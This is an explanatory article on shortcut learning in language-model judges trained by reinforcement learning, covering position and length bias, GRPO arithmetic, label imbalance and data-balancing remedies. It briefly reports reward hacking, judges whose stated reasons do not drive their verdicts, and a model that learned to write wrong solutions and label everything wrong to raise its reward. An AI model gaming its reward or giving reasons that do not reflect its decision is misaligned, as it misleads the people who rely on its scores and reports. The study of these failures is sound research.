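# Shortcut learning when judge models are trained by reinforcement on their verdicts

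## How a judge model is trained on its verdicts, and what counts as a shortcut

A judge model is a language model that evaluates the answers of other language models. It reads a question and one or more answers, writes out reasons, and ends with a verdict. It is also called a generative reward model, because it generates text and developers often use its verdicts as rewards for training other models. Since 2025 many developers have trained judges by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs and training raises the probability of those that scored well. In the simplest version, an output scores only if its verdict matches a stored label marking the better answer. The worry about shortcut learning is that such a judge will learn to predict the label from something easy to detect, such as the order or length of the answers, and will write reasons that play no part in its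 choice.

### One pair and its label

Most of the research concerns pairwise judges, which see two answers together and pick one, rather than pointwise judges, which score one answer at a time. *JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) includes a real example in which the task asks for study notes on the history of the USA. Answer 1 is a repetitive paragraph that dates the country's founding to 1775. Answer 2 is a numbered list of fourteen dated events, from independence in 1776 to the 21st Amendment in 1933. Three human annotators each chose answer 2. The judge, a fairly small model, wrote several paragraphs explaining that answer 1 is vague, repetitive and wrong about the founding date, while answer 2 gives specific and accurate facts. It then gave answer 1 a score of 2 out of 10 and answer 2 a score of 9, so its verdict agreed with the human label.

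The judge may have chosen answer 2 by judging competently, but the rules "choose the numbered list" and "choose the second answer" would have led to the same choice. Nobody can tell from the verdict alone which of these produced it.

The label can come from a person, another model, or the way the pair was built. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. Two people agreed on 81% of the pairs where neither declared a tie, so human labels carry a good deal of noise. In *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) had GPT-4 score 100,000 training pairs. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) built pairs whose better answer was known in advance. For chat prompts, they made the worse answer by having a model respond to a distorted version of the prompt; for mathematics problems,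 they took a response with the wrong final result. Labels from any of these sources usually come without an explanation. In *Think-J*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) point out that preference data typically hold a binary choice and no record of the thinking behind it.

Developers use judges to compare models on open-ended tasks, which have no answer key, and to supply rewards when training a model on such tasks. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on a large open model, describes a judge that compares each new response with a fixed reference response. The judge's confidence that the new response wins becomes the reward. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), developers first trained a judge by reinforcement learning to match human annotations about privacy, then used it to score every pair within a group of sampled responses. A biased judge does more harm in training than in evaluation. If a judge favors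 long answers, a model trained on its verdicts learns to write long answers. *DynaCF* (2026) links this amplification of bias to reward hacking, where a model raises its score without doing the task better.

### One training step

The usual algorithm is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a model on mathematics problems. Applied to a judge, one step begins with a single question and its two answers. The judge produces a group of rollouts, each a separate set of reasons with its own verdict. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) uses groups of 8; Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *J4R*, used 32. Each rollout then earns the verdict-match reward: 1 if its verdict equals the label, 0 if not. The algorithm converts these rewards into advantages:

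advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the label is B, and six rollouts out of eight choose B. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. The algorithm assigns a rollout's advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in it, then adjusts the model so that tokens with a positive advantage become more probable in that context and tokens with a negative one less probable. To keep the step small, the algorithm caps how much a change in any token's probability can count and penalizes drift away from a reference copy of the model. In the history example, the sentence that catches the 1775 error would receive the same credit as a sentence of padding beside it.

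With rewards of 1 and 0, the advantages depend only on *q*, the share of correct rollouts in the group. A correct rollout gets √((1−*q*)/*q*) and a wrong one gets −√(*q*/(1−*q*)). One correct verdict among eight therefore has an advantage of about +2.65, and one wrong verdict among eight has about −2.65. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists among the method's built-in biases. If all eight verdicts agree, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair in that step.

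Published reward schemes vary, though less than it may seem. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for an incorrect one, which after normalization gives the same advantages as 1 and 0. Xu and colleagues also add or subtract half a point depending on whether the formatting is correct. JudgeLRM gives 2 points for ranking the two answers correctly, −1.5 for failing to, and up to 1.2 more for scores that are close to the reference scores and far enough apart. None of these terms depends on the content of the judge's reasons. This kind of training is called outcome-only training.

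### Shortcuts and the swap test

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) is the source of the general idea. It defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. In its toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. The network scores well on new pictures of the same kind, but drops to random guessing when location no longer indicates the shape, because it learned location and ignored shape. Ordinary test data could not have revealed this, because both rules give the same answers when the shapes are in their usual corners.

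For a judge, a shortcut is a rule that predicts the label in the training data without assessing the answers. *DynaCF* lists length, formatting, confident phrasing and stock expressions as the usual candidates in reward models generally. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) adds flattery. If the preferred answers in training mostly flatter users, the reward model misjudges test pairs in which the better answer doesn't flatter them. Some of these features are hard to classify, since a longer answer is sometimes better because it covers more. Length becomes a shortcut when the judge relies on it instead of checking what the extra text contains.

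Order is a clearer case, because the position of an answer has no bearing on its quality. Position bias is a tendency to prefer an answer because of whether it is shown first or second. Researchers measure it by presenting each pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the judge prefers a different answer after the swap; many papers report its complement, consistency. Consistent accuracy is the share of pairs that the judge gets right in both orders. These measures can distinguish judges that have the same plain accuracy. The table gives the expected scores of four imaginary judges on order-balanced data, in which the better answer comes first in exactly half the pairs, with no ties allowed.

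| Judge | Accuracy | Consistent accuracy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Always answers "A" (the first answer) | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Always picks the longer answer | share of pairs where the longer answer is better | same as accuracy | 0% |
| Always right | 100% | 100% | 0% |

A judge that flips on a pair is right in exactly one of the two orders, so accuracy over both orders equals consistent accuracy plus half the flip rate. A judge that flips a coin has a consistent accuracy of 25%, so 40% is well above chance even though it is below 50%. The third row shows a limit of the swap test, since a judge that only compares lengths passes it perfectly.

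Position bias persists. In *FiRE* (2026), a machine translation study, language models compared English-to-Chinese translations with an average consistency between 65.6% and 67.4%, depending on the criterion, so about a third of the judgments changed when the order of the translations was swapped. Models built for extended reasoning were generally more consistent. The size of the bias also varies by model. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini gave most of its votes to the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, too few to distinguish from chance in a sample that small. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) notes that finding the pairs whose verdict depends on order ordinarily means running every pair twice, including the many whose verdict never changes.

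### From prompted judges to trained ones

The first systematic measurements, in 2023, tested general-purpose models that were prompted to judge but not trained for it. Zheng and colleagues generated two similar answers to each question and had the models judge them in both orders. GPT-4 kept its preference in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%, and all three tended to favor the first answer. The test was hard, since even people could not always tell the answers apart, and *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) confirmed that GPT-4's verdicts conflict most often when the two answers are close in quality. Zheng and colleagues also padded 23 answers by putting a reworded copy of a list before the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each rated the padded version higher 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. To counter position bias, they proposed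 judging each pair in both orders and declaring a tie if the verdicts disagree. Zhu and colleagues objected that this doubles the number of judgments and leaves the judge as biased as before. They instead used swapping during supervised training, where a model learns to imitate example judgments. Each example could also appear with its answers exchanged and GPT-4's scores exchanged to match. In a small trial with 3,500 examples, this swap augmentation raised consistency from 73.45% to 78.89%, while agreement with GPT-4 barely changed, from 75.87% to 76.51%. Enlarging the training set to 100,000 examples, without swapping, raised consistency further, to 82.62%, but many verdicts still changed with the order of the answers.

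Another drawback of imitation is that a person or a stronger model must write the example judgments. Reinforcement learning needs only the label, and a verdict of A or B is easy to check against it. Several groups took this route in 2025. The JudgeLRM team used reinforcement learning alone. The RM-R1 team first trained their model to imitate reasoning written by stronger models and then switched to GRPO, and Huang and colleagues did the same with only 707 worked examples. Whitehouse and colleagues and Xu and colleagues changed the training to discourage order effects. Xu's group did so after observing that judges trained by reinforcement learning still often changed their verdicts on hard reasoning problems when the answers were swapped. Accuracy generally rose on the groups' chosen benchmarks, but the effect on position bias was more mixed than the headline figures suggest. JudgeLRM's larger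 model was consistent on 84.50% of pairs, up from 77.11% for the model it started from. Its bias toward the first answer fell from 12.96% to 5.39%, but its bias toward the second stayed at about 10%. When its verdict did change with the order, the trained judge therefore favored the second answer about twice as often as the first, a more lopsided pattern than before training.

### Three separate questions

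Much of the confusion about trained judges comes from running together three questions that need different tests and can have different answers.

An experimenter can test whether a judge uses a shortcut by changing the order, length or formatting of the answers while keeping their substance fixed, and checking whether the verdict changes.

To test whether a judge's reasons are sound, one can compare the text it writes with the reasons of a careful human. A judge can choose correctly and still fail this test, which is why the developers of Step 3.5 Flash lower the training reward when a correct preference rests on flawed logic.

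To test whether a judge model's reasons affect its verdict, the experimenter has to alter or remove the reasons and see whether the verdict changes.

In the history example the reasons are sound, since the country did not declare independence in 1775, but they may not have determined the verdict. The judge might have chosen answer 2 for its tidy format and then written an accurate justification. Zhu and colleagues' judge prints its scores before its reasons, so the reasons cannot have influenced the scores. When they had the judge explain first, its position bias became more evenly split between the first and second answers, but its accuracy did not improve (agreement with GPT-4 went from 75.87% to 75.54%). That was a small judge trained on 3,500 supervised examples, so the result may not carry over to judges that reinforcement learning has trained to reason at length.

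A judge's written reasoning can also determine its verdict and still be unsound. If a judge writes "answer 2 is longer, so it is more thorough" and picks answer 2 for that reason, the reasoning is itself the shortcut.

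## Why a verdict-match reward pays for guessing

A pairwise judge has only two possible verdicts, so one that picks at random matches the label half the time. The verdict-match reward has the same form as the reward that worked well in mathematics, where a model earns a point only for a correct final answer. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this success does not carry over to judging. The answer to an open mathematics problem could be any number or formula, so guesses are almost never right and few unsound arguments reach the correct answer. A correct answer is therefore good evidence of sound reasoning. A correct verdict is weaker evidence, because an unsound argument can easily end at the right one of two options.

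Developers of mathematics models already distrust questions with few possible answers. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (Guo, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that the teams behind Kimi k1.5 and Seed-Thinking-v1.5 dropped multiple-choice questions from training or rewrote them as open ones. Developers of pairwise judges can't do this, since choosing between two answers is the task itself. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had the same problem in *FAPO* when they trained a model to detect errors in mathematics solutions. The model could often guess "yes" or "no" without finding the error, so they also had it locate the error and gave it less reward the further its answer was from the correct location.

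### What a lucky guess earns

In the earlier group of eight rollouts, the six correct ones each have an advantage of +0.58 and the two wrong ones −1.73. Suppose that in four of the eight the judge checked the answers carefully and chose correctly, while in the other four it guessed and was right twice. Training reinforces the lucky guesses exactly as much as the careful checks, because both have an advantage of +0.58. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* that the words in which a judge settles on its criteria also get no separate credit, even if the choice of criteria decided the verdict.

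Suppose a judge guesses in 40% of its rollouts and is right half the time, while in the other 60% it reasons and is right 90% of the time. Out of 100 rollouts, guessing produces 20 correct verdicts and reasoning produces 54, so guesses make up 20 of the 74 rewarded rollouts, or 27%. The table repeats the calculation for tasks with more possible answers, with everything else the same.

| Possible answers | Chance that a guess is right | Guesses among rewarded rollouts |
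|---|---|---|
| 2 (a pairwise verdict) | 50% | 27% |
| 4 | 25% | 16% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Flawed reasoning is seldom a pure coin flip, though. Guo and colleagues describe it as a mixture:

P(right answer | flawed reasoning) = (1 − λ)*s* + λ/*n*

Here *n* is the number of options, λ is the weight of random guessing, between 0 and 1, and *s* is the chance that a systematic preference leads the model to the right option despite its flawed reasoning. With two options, pure guessing is right 50% of the time, and flawed reasoning is right 70% of the time if λ is 0.5 and *s* is 0.9.

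In a multiple-choice exam, *s* is high when the wrong options are easy to dismiss. To measure how much this matters, Guo and colleagues trained two small models on exam questions cut down to two options, then tested them on questions with ten. Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.36% and Qwen2-7B scored 39.87% when the wrong option in training was the one the model found least tempting. They scored 53.22% and 46.98% when it was the most tempting one. A blind guess had the same 50% chance in both cases, so the number of possible answers is only part of the problem. For a judge, the rejected answer is like the wrong option, and the judge learns little from a pair if a superficial flaw gives that answer away.

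### Random guesses cancel on average

A judge can learn to guess less even when training rewards its lucky guesses, because training also penalizes the unlucky ones. In the group of eight, the two lucky guesses gain a total of 1.15 and the two unlucky guesses lose a total of 3.46, for a net loss of 2.31, so guessing becomes less likely overall. The four careful checks gain a total of 2.31.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proved a general version of this. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning ends in a correct answer, β the chance that unsound reasoning does, and *p* the share of rollouts whose reasoning is sound. In a large group the average advantages approach:

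sound reasoning: (1 − *p*)(α − β) ÷ σ

unsound reasoning: −*p*(α − β) ÷ σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If α is greater than β, sound reasoning has a positive average advantage and training makes it more common. In the second illustration, treating every rollout that reasons as sound, the averages are +0.36 for reasoning and −0.55 for guessing. Coin-flip guesses should therefore lose out to any method that beats a coin flip. They still add noise, which matters most when the judge's reasoning is little better than chance and α − β is small.

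Measurements on math problems give the theorem mixed support. Wen and colleagues followed a 32-billion-parameter model through training and found that the share of its correct answers with sound reasoning rose slowly from the first steps. After 180 steps, many correct answers to the easier problems still rested on flawed reasoning. Ding and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the same problem set. Its accuracy climbed steadily, but the share of its correct rollouts with flawed reasoning stayed at about 30%. Both groups used another language model to grade the reasoning, so some of the disagreement may come from the graders.

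Ding and colleagues also found that flawed rollouts with correct answers help the model improve quickly early in training, when it can rarely produce a fully sound solution. Penalizing these rollouts from the start slowed the early gains but led to better results later.

### A systematic shortcut does not cancel

The proof depends on sound reasoning leading to correct answers more often than unsound reasoning, and a shortcut can break that condition. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a model may bring biases from its earlier training that happen to lead to correct answers, and that reinforcement learning may then strengthen those biases.

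A coin flip is right in about half the rollouts on every pair, whereas the rule "pick the longer answer" is always right on pairs whose longer answer is better and always wrong on pairs whose shorter answer is better. Suppose, again as an illustration, that in groups of eight, 40% of rollouts follow this rule and 60% use careful reading, which is right 90% of the time. When the longer answer is better, the rule's average advantage is about +0.15 and careful reading's is about −0.10, because careful reading sometimes fails. When the shorter answer is better, the rule's average advantage is about −1.00 and careful reading's is about +0.67.

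Averaged over all pairs, training favors the rule if it fits the label on more than about 87% of them, which is less than the 90% accuracy of the careful reading it displaces. The threshold is lower because dividing by the group's standard deviation gives more weight to pairs that the group nearly always gets right, which *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) describes as a difficulty bias. Without the division, the threshold would be 90%. If careful reading is right only 65% of the time, the rule needs to fit the label on just 63% of pairs, so a weak judge is much easier to pull toward a shortcut than a strong one.

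More data from the same source does not solve this, because it averages out random errors but repeats the same regularity and strengthens the same rule. For example, if most of the correct verdicts are A, more data reinforces "always answer A". *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a simplified mathematical model of training, where reinforcement learning strengthens an intermediate step only to the extent that the step raises the chance of final success. If the correct steps do not raise that chance, training can settle on a wrong procedure even when the model is capable of the right one and has enough data to learn it.

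The same mechanism can favor good methods. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) trained a model on puzzles that give a function's code and output and ask for inputs that would produce that output. They argue that rewarding only the final answer implicitly favors methods that rule out many wrong answers at each step. Their model learned to work backward from the output, and did so in 85% of cases on puzzles like those in training. On three harder sets, it used this method less than half the time and otherwise tried inputs by brute force. A judge has less need for an efficient method, because a single observation about length may be enough to choose between two answers.

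If these arguments are right, outcome-only training should do best where careful checking is far more accurate than any shortcut. Hong and colleagues' results fit this. They compared outcome-only training with a method in which the judge also learned from human annotators' written reasons. At 30 billion parameters, the two judges scored 95.59% and 95.63% on mathematics pairs in the benchmark RM-Bench. On chat pairs, where the deciding criterion is less obvious, the outcome-only judge scored 74.07% and the other 80.53%. The comparison doesn't show that the outcome-only judge used a shortcut on chat, since it may have reasoned carefully from the wrong criteria.

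### When the shortcut is also shorter

A judge can apply "pick the longer answer" in one sentence, while checking facts may take several paragraphs and leaves more room for mistakes. The original form of GRPO adds a small incentive to guess, because it divides each rollout's contribution by its length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* points out that shorter correct outputs therefore produce larger updates than longer correct ones. Each token of a correct 100-token guess counts ten times as much as each token of a correct 1,000-token check. The effect on training is probably modest. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), it is not very significant in GRPO, where the contributions of correct and incorrect outputs roughly balance, and is stronger in GSPO, a related algorithm that weighs whole outputs instead of single tokens.

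Deliberately rewarding brevity is more dangerous. Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2026), in *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*, studied mathematics problems on which the automatic answer checker was nearly perfect. They cut off each rollout after 90% of its reasoning and had the model finish it several times. For short, correct rollouts on hard problems, only 74% of the new endings were correct on average. Many of these rollouts had evidently not settled the answer by the cutoff, yet a brevity bonus would have favored them.

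Qian and colleagues then replaced each rollout's reward with the average score of eight such endings. One model's accuracy on the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition, reached 95.4%, compared with 91.5% under ordinary GRPO. Gains on most other tests were smaller. Rewarding lucky answers therefore seems to do some harm even in mathematics, where a guess is far less likely to be correct than a judge's guess at a verdict.

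Reinforcement learning can lengthen or shorten reasoning, depending on whether the extra reasoning improves the answer. Wen and colleagues argue that training favors long reasoning wherever it is right more often than short reasoning, which would explain why the outputs of mathematics models tend to grow. Guo and colleagues cite a model trained on medical multiple-choice questions that learned to skip the reasoning and answer directly, evidently because the reasoning did not improve its answers. A model may also keep writing out reasoning that the reward does not improve. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that models can solve many tasks in ReasoningGym, a collection of reasoning puzzles, without any written reasoning, so training can raise accuracy without shaping what they write.

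### Mathematics and judging compared

Wang and colleagues tested directly for a difference between mathematics and judging. For mathematics, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare each model's solutions to the 500 problems in MATH-500 with reference solutions, grading both the reasoning and the final answer. For judging, they used the validation set of HelpSteer3, a collection of answer pairs whose human annotators explained their choices. They used a simple rule to check whether the judge's verdict matched the label, and Gemini 2.5 Pro to measure how far its critique (its stated reasons) agreed with the human one.

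Correct answers with invalid reasoning were common in judging but extremely rare in mathematics for every model tested. In one of the paper's examples, a question about the causes of the French Revolution, the human annotator preferred answer A and objected to historical inaccuracies in answer B. The judge also preferred A, but wrote that both answers were factually correct and that A was better structured.

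The table gives the results for three judges, with flawed critiques as a percentage of correct verdicts. For comparison, the last column gives a rough estimate of the share of correct verdicts that would be lucky guesses if a judge either knew the better answer or flipped a coin. Such a judge would make about as many lucky guesses as wrong verdicts, so at accuracy *a* the share would be (1 − *a*)/*a*.

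| Judge | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Correct verdicts with flawed critiques | Expected from coin flips alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-7B | 64.99% | 44.24% | 54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.42% | 33.62% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.07% | 26.10% | 22% |

So the RM-R1 judge was right for sound reasons on only about 36% of all pairs. Wang and colleagues say that overall the problem affects 20–30% of correct verdicts, which understates it for two of these three judges. Claude and Gemini gave more flawed critiques than guessing by coin flip would produce. They may have used cues that predict the label better than chance, or the grader may have rejected sound critiques.

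The second possibility is real because the two tasks had different standards. A mathematics solution can be checked step by step, but one answer can be better than another for several reasons, and the annotator may have written down only one. A judge that gave a different good reason would count as flawed. Wang and colleagues checked the grading method against their own labels for 49 critiques. Gemini agreed with them on between 39 and 46, depending on how it calculated similarity, which is decent agreement on a very small sample. Gemini also graded itself, and it scored best of the three. Wang and colleagues later used critique similarity as a training reward.

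Mathematics may look cleaner in this test than it generally is. Ding and colleagues used another language model to grade the correct rollouts of three models on a different set of problems, and found at least one logically invalid step in 20–40% of them. A solution can contain an invalid step without being a guess, so these figures don't refute the argument about small answer spaces. But they suggest that the size of the gap between mathematics and judging depends heavily on the problems chosen and on what counts as a flaw.

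The comparison also doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the flawed critiques. It measured finished models, and two of the three are general-purpose models rather than specialized judges. This version of RM-R1 was trained to match verdicts, but its developers started from a model that DeepSeek had already trained to imitate the reasoning of its larger model R1, so the flaws could have come from the starting model. Finding out would require measuring the same judge before and after reinforcement learning.

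## Balancing the preference data by label, length and style

A shortcut helps a judge earn reward only while some easily detected feature predicts the label in the training data. Developers can therefore weaken that correlation before training by choosing or altering the examples. Balancing the labels is a natural first step, because if one label is more common, a judge can favor it without reading the answers.

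### Why uneven labels favor a fixed verdict

The arithmetic is simplest for a judge that labels a single solution correct or wrong. In *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve mathematics problems and critique their own solutions. A critique received a reward of 0.7 if its final judgment was right and 0 otherwise, regardless of its reasoning.

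Suppose 30% of the solutions are correct and the judge cannot tell which. Always answering "wrong" earns an average reward of 0.49 (0.7 × 0.7), tossing a coin earns 0.35, and always answering "correct" earns 0.21. The judge therefore gets the highest average reward by calling every solution wrong.

More generally, let *c* be the share of solutions that are correct, P₁ the chance that the judge recognizes a correct solution, and P₂ the chance that it recognizes a wrong one. Then:

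expected reward = 0.7 × [*c*P₁ + (1 − *c*)P₂]

Yang and colleagues assume that over a few training steps the judge can raise one of these chances only by lowering the other, so that P₁ + P₂ stays at some constant *S*. Substituting gives:

expected reward = 0.7 × [(2*c* − 1)P₁ + (1 − *c*)*S*]

If fewer than half the solutions are correct, 2*c* − 1 is negative and the judge earns more by recognizing fewer of the correct ones. When the team trained Qwen2.5-7B, *c* rose from about 0.1 early in training to about 0.45 late in training, so the judge had an incentive to answer "wrong" throughout. At the start, always answering "wrong" would have earned 0.63.

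Label imbalance also biases a judge that has some evidence toward the more common label. If 30% of solutions are correct, the evidence has to favor "correct" by more than 7 to 3 before that verdict earns a higher expected reward than "wrong". This bias is sensible if the judge will always work on data with the same mix, but it does harm when the mix changes.

Even with GRPO's normalization within groups, the judge has an incentive to answer "wrong" when most solutions in the training data are wrong. If it can't tell the solutions apart, each wrong solution pushes it toward "wrong" as strongly as each correct one pushes it toward "correct", so the larger number of wrong solutions biases it toward "wrong". Once nearly every rollout gives that verdict, most groups are unanimous and provide no training signal, which leaves little to correct the bias.

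Another of the team's experiments supports this account. They raised the reward for catching a wrong solution to 0.8 and cut the reward for recognizing a correct one to 0.6. The judge's "correct" verdicts became more reliable, but it missed more correct solutions. Swapping the two rewards had the opposite effect.

### Reweighting, filtering and extra rewards

Yang and colleagues tried two remedies. One changes the reward to 0.35/*c* for recognizing a correct solution and 0.35/(1 − *c*) for recognizing a wrong one. With 30% of solutions correct, these come to about 1.17 and 0.50. The expected reward becomes:

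*c*P₁ × 0.35/*c* + (1 − *c*)P₂ × 0.35/(1 − *c*) = 0.35 × (P₁ + P₂)

The share *c* cancels out, and the expected reward is now 0.7 times the judge's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two classes. Always answering "wrong", always answering "correct" and tossing a coin all earn 0.35, and the judge can earn more only by telling correct solutions from wrong ones. *Decoupled Predictive Decision Making* (2026) uses balanced accuracy to test models that check reasoning steps after seeing past examples in the prompt. Between 66% and 95% of those examples were correct steps. The prompted models averaged 59.86%, not far above the 50% that a constant answer scores, so uneven labels may sway a model even without training.

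The other remedy filters the data by keeping one correct and one wrong solution per question, chosen at random, and dropping questions whose solutions are all correct or all wrong. On a test set with equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, Qwen2.5-7B reached an average critique accuracy of 74.9% with random sampling, 77.4% with random sampling and the reweighted reward, and 78.6% with the filter. The uneven labels made the judge less accurate, but it still scored well above the 50% that a constant answer would have scored.

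The filter may also have helped because each question supplies one correct and one wrong solution, so the question's difficulty no longer predicts the label. With random sampling, a judge can learn to answer "wrong" whenever a problem looks hard, and reweighting by the overall share of each label does little to remove that shortcut. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the first.

Reweighting the reward by label has no effect in standard GRPO. All the rollouts on one solution share a label, so the weight multiplies all their rewards by the same number, and dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels it. Yang's team put critiques and solutions in the same group before computing advantages, so the size of the reward still matters. With ordinary groups, a developer would have to apply the weights after normalization or balance the data instead.

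These results come from mathematics problems and models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, in a comparison that trained critique and problem-solving together. When the team trained only on critiques of solutions that the model generated during training, the model learned to produce wrong solutions and label every solution wrong. This was possible because the model's own solutions determined how often each label was correct. For critique-only training, a fixed set of solutions worked much better.

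*StepWiser* (2025) reports a larger effect from a smaller imbalance. Its developers used GRPO to train judges that check individual steps in math solutions. Under one labeling method, 70.2% of the steps counted as correct, and early judges could score well by answering "correct" most of the time. The developers then discarded steps from the larger class until the labels were even. To measure the benefit, they also trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on data in which 56.5% of the labels were "correct". It scored 47.9 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in a solution, while the judge trained on even data scored 60.5.

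The drop is surprisingly large, since always answering "correct" would have earned only 0.565 per step instead of 0.5. The scoring may explain part of it. ProcessBench takes the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with right and wrong final answers, so a judge that gets 90% on one kind and 30% on the other scores 45, where an ordinary average would give 60. But the developers also report that the bias toward "correct" grew during training until the model collapsed.

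Labels can be far more uneven outside mathematics. In *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a judge on answers to search-engine queries, with a human label for each of about 93,000 sentences. Since 86.86% of the sentences were correct, they focused on the F1 score for incorrect sentences, which is high only if the judge catches most errors and raises few false alarms.

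After supervised training, the judge scored 0.338. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct labels lowered the score, which kept falling as training went on. The score rose only when the team added a reward for identifying an incorrect sentence and a penalty for missing one. It then reached 0.345, so these additions mostly prevented the decline. Ma and colleagues suggest that the score may also have fallen because the task leaves little room to discover new ways of reasoning, so further training tends to overfit.

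### The same problem in pairs

For a pairwise judge, the label is the position of the better answer. If the better answer comes first in 70% of the training pairs, always answering "A" earns an average reward of 0.7 per pair, compared with 0.5 for guessing at random. This imbalance can arise by accident, for example if a script always puts the preferred answer in the same slot.

Pairs are easier to balance than single solutions because a developer can swap the answers and keep all the data. Ordering the answers at random gets close to an even split. In 1,000 pairs, the share of "A" labels would usually fall between 47% and 53%. Putting the better answer first in exactly half the pairs is just as easy, and so is including both orders of every pair.

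Developers need to balance the order of the better and worse answers within each data source and type of question, not just across the whole dataset. If the better answer comes first in most mathematics pairs and second in most chat pairs, the dataset may be balanced overall, but the judge can still earn reward by answering "A" on mathematics and "B" on chat.

### Length can be a reason as well as a cue

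Swapping the answers does nothing about length bias, which is also harder to correct because length is sometimes relevant. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) cites studies in which human annotators often preferred longer answers even when the content was the same. But *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes an analysis that attributes most of the advantage of long answers to the extra information in them. A developer who removes all preference for longer answers may therefore remove some good judgment too.

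Experiments on prompted judges separate the effect of length from that of content by editing the answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five models on pairs where one answer was cut short and on pairs where one contained added filler. All five usually chose the complete answer over the shortened one, with accuracy between 88% and 100%. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 marked down filler, while the other three tended to favor length regardless of content.

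Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, ran a harsher test using school mathematics problems. They replaced the correct solution with its bare final answer, about 2 tokens long, and left the wrong solution at an average of 139 tokens. Across eight prompted judges, 31.3% of the examples went from a correct verdict to a wrong one. On the altered pairs, accuracy was 76.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 20.2% for LLaMA-3.1-8B. The edit removed the working as well as shortening the solution, so these figures probably overstate the effect of length alone.

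Much of the other evidence concerns scalar reward models, which give each answer a score without writing reasons. Kim and colleagues tested one on pairs in which people had preferred a clearly shorter answer, and it scored that answer higher only 24.9% of the time. Preference training can thus produce a strong bias toward longer answers, but a scalar model cannot reason about whether the extra text is useful. A judge that writes out its reasons might do better, or it might only justify the same bias more convincingly.

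### Matching lengths and creating counterfactual pairs

The simplest way to balance the data by length is to keep only pairs of answers with similar lengths, which prevents training from rewarding the judge for picking the longer one. But this filter doesn't penalize that habit, so a judge whose starting model already favors long answers may keep it. The filter also discards pairs in which one answer is better because it covers more.

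An alternative is to keep pairs of unequal length but arrange for the longer answer to be better in half of them. Always choosing the longer answer then earns no more reward on average than guessing. Natural data may contain too few pairs in which the shorter answer is better, especially when the lengths differ greatly, so some researchers write new ones.

Kim and colleagues created counterfactual pairs, in which they changed either the length or the content of an answer and held the other roughly fixed. They sampled 50,000 pairs whose preferred answer was longer, then had GPT-4o-mini write about 945,000 variants. It changed the length by paraphrasing and by adding or deleting filler and repetition, and it changed the content by, for instance, removing details or replacing facts. A trained classifier checked whether each variant had kept or changed the meaning as intended.

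The team then scored the answers with a 3-billion-parameter reference reward model. They classed a pair as length-biased if more than half of the length changes reversed the model's preference within that pair. By this criterion, 47.43% of the pairs were length-biased.

Suppose the reference model prefers a long answer X to a short answer Y, but prefers Y once X is cut to Y's length. The new training data then include Y as the winner over the shortened X, and X as the winner over a version of itself with similar length but worse content. These examples train the reward model to disregard extra length but still penalize worse content.

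Full retraining on these data raised the score on pairs with a shorter preferred answer from 24.9% to 49.3%, while training only a small set of added parameters left it at 24.8%. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the fully retrained model's result shows that it stopped favoring longer answers, but not that it learned to choose well. Its average on the first version of RewardBench, a general test of reward models, was also close to 50% both before and after retraining.

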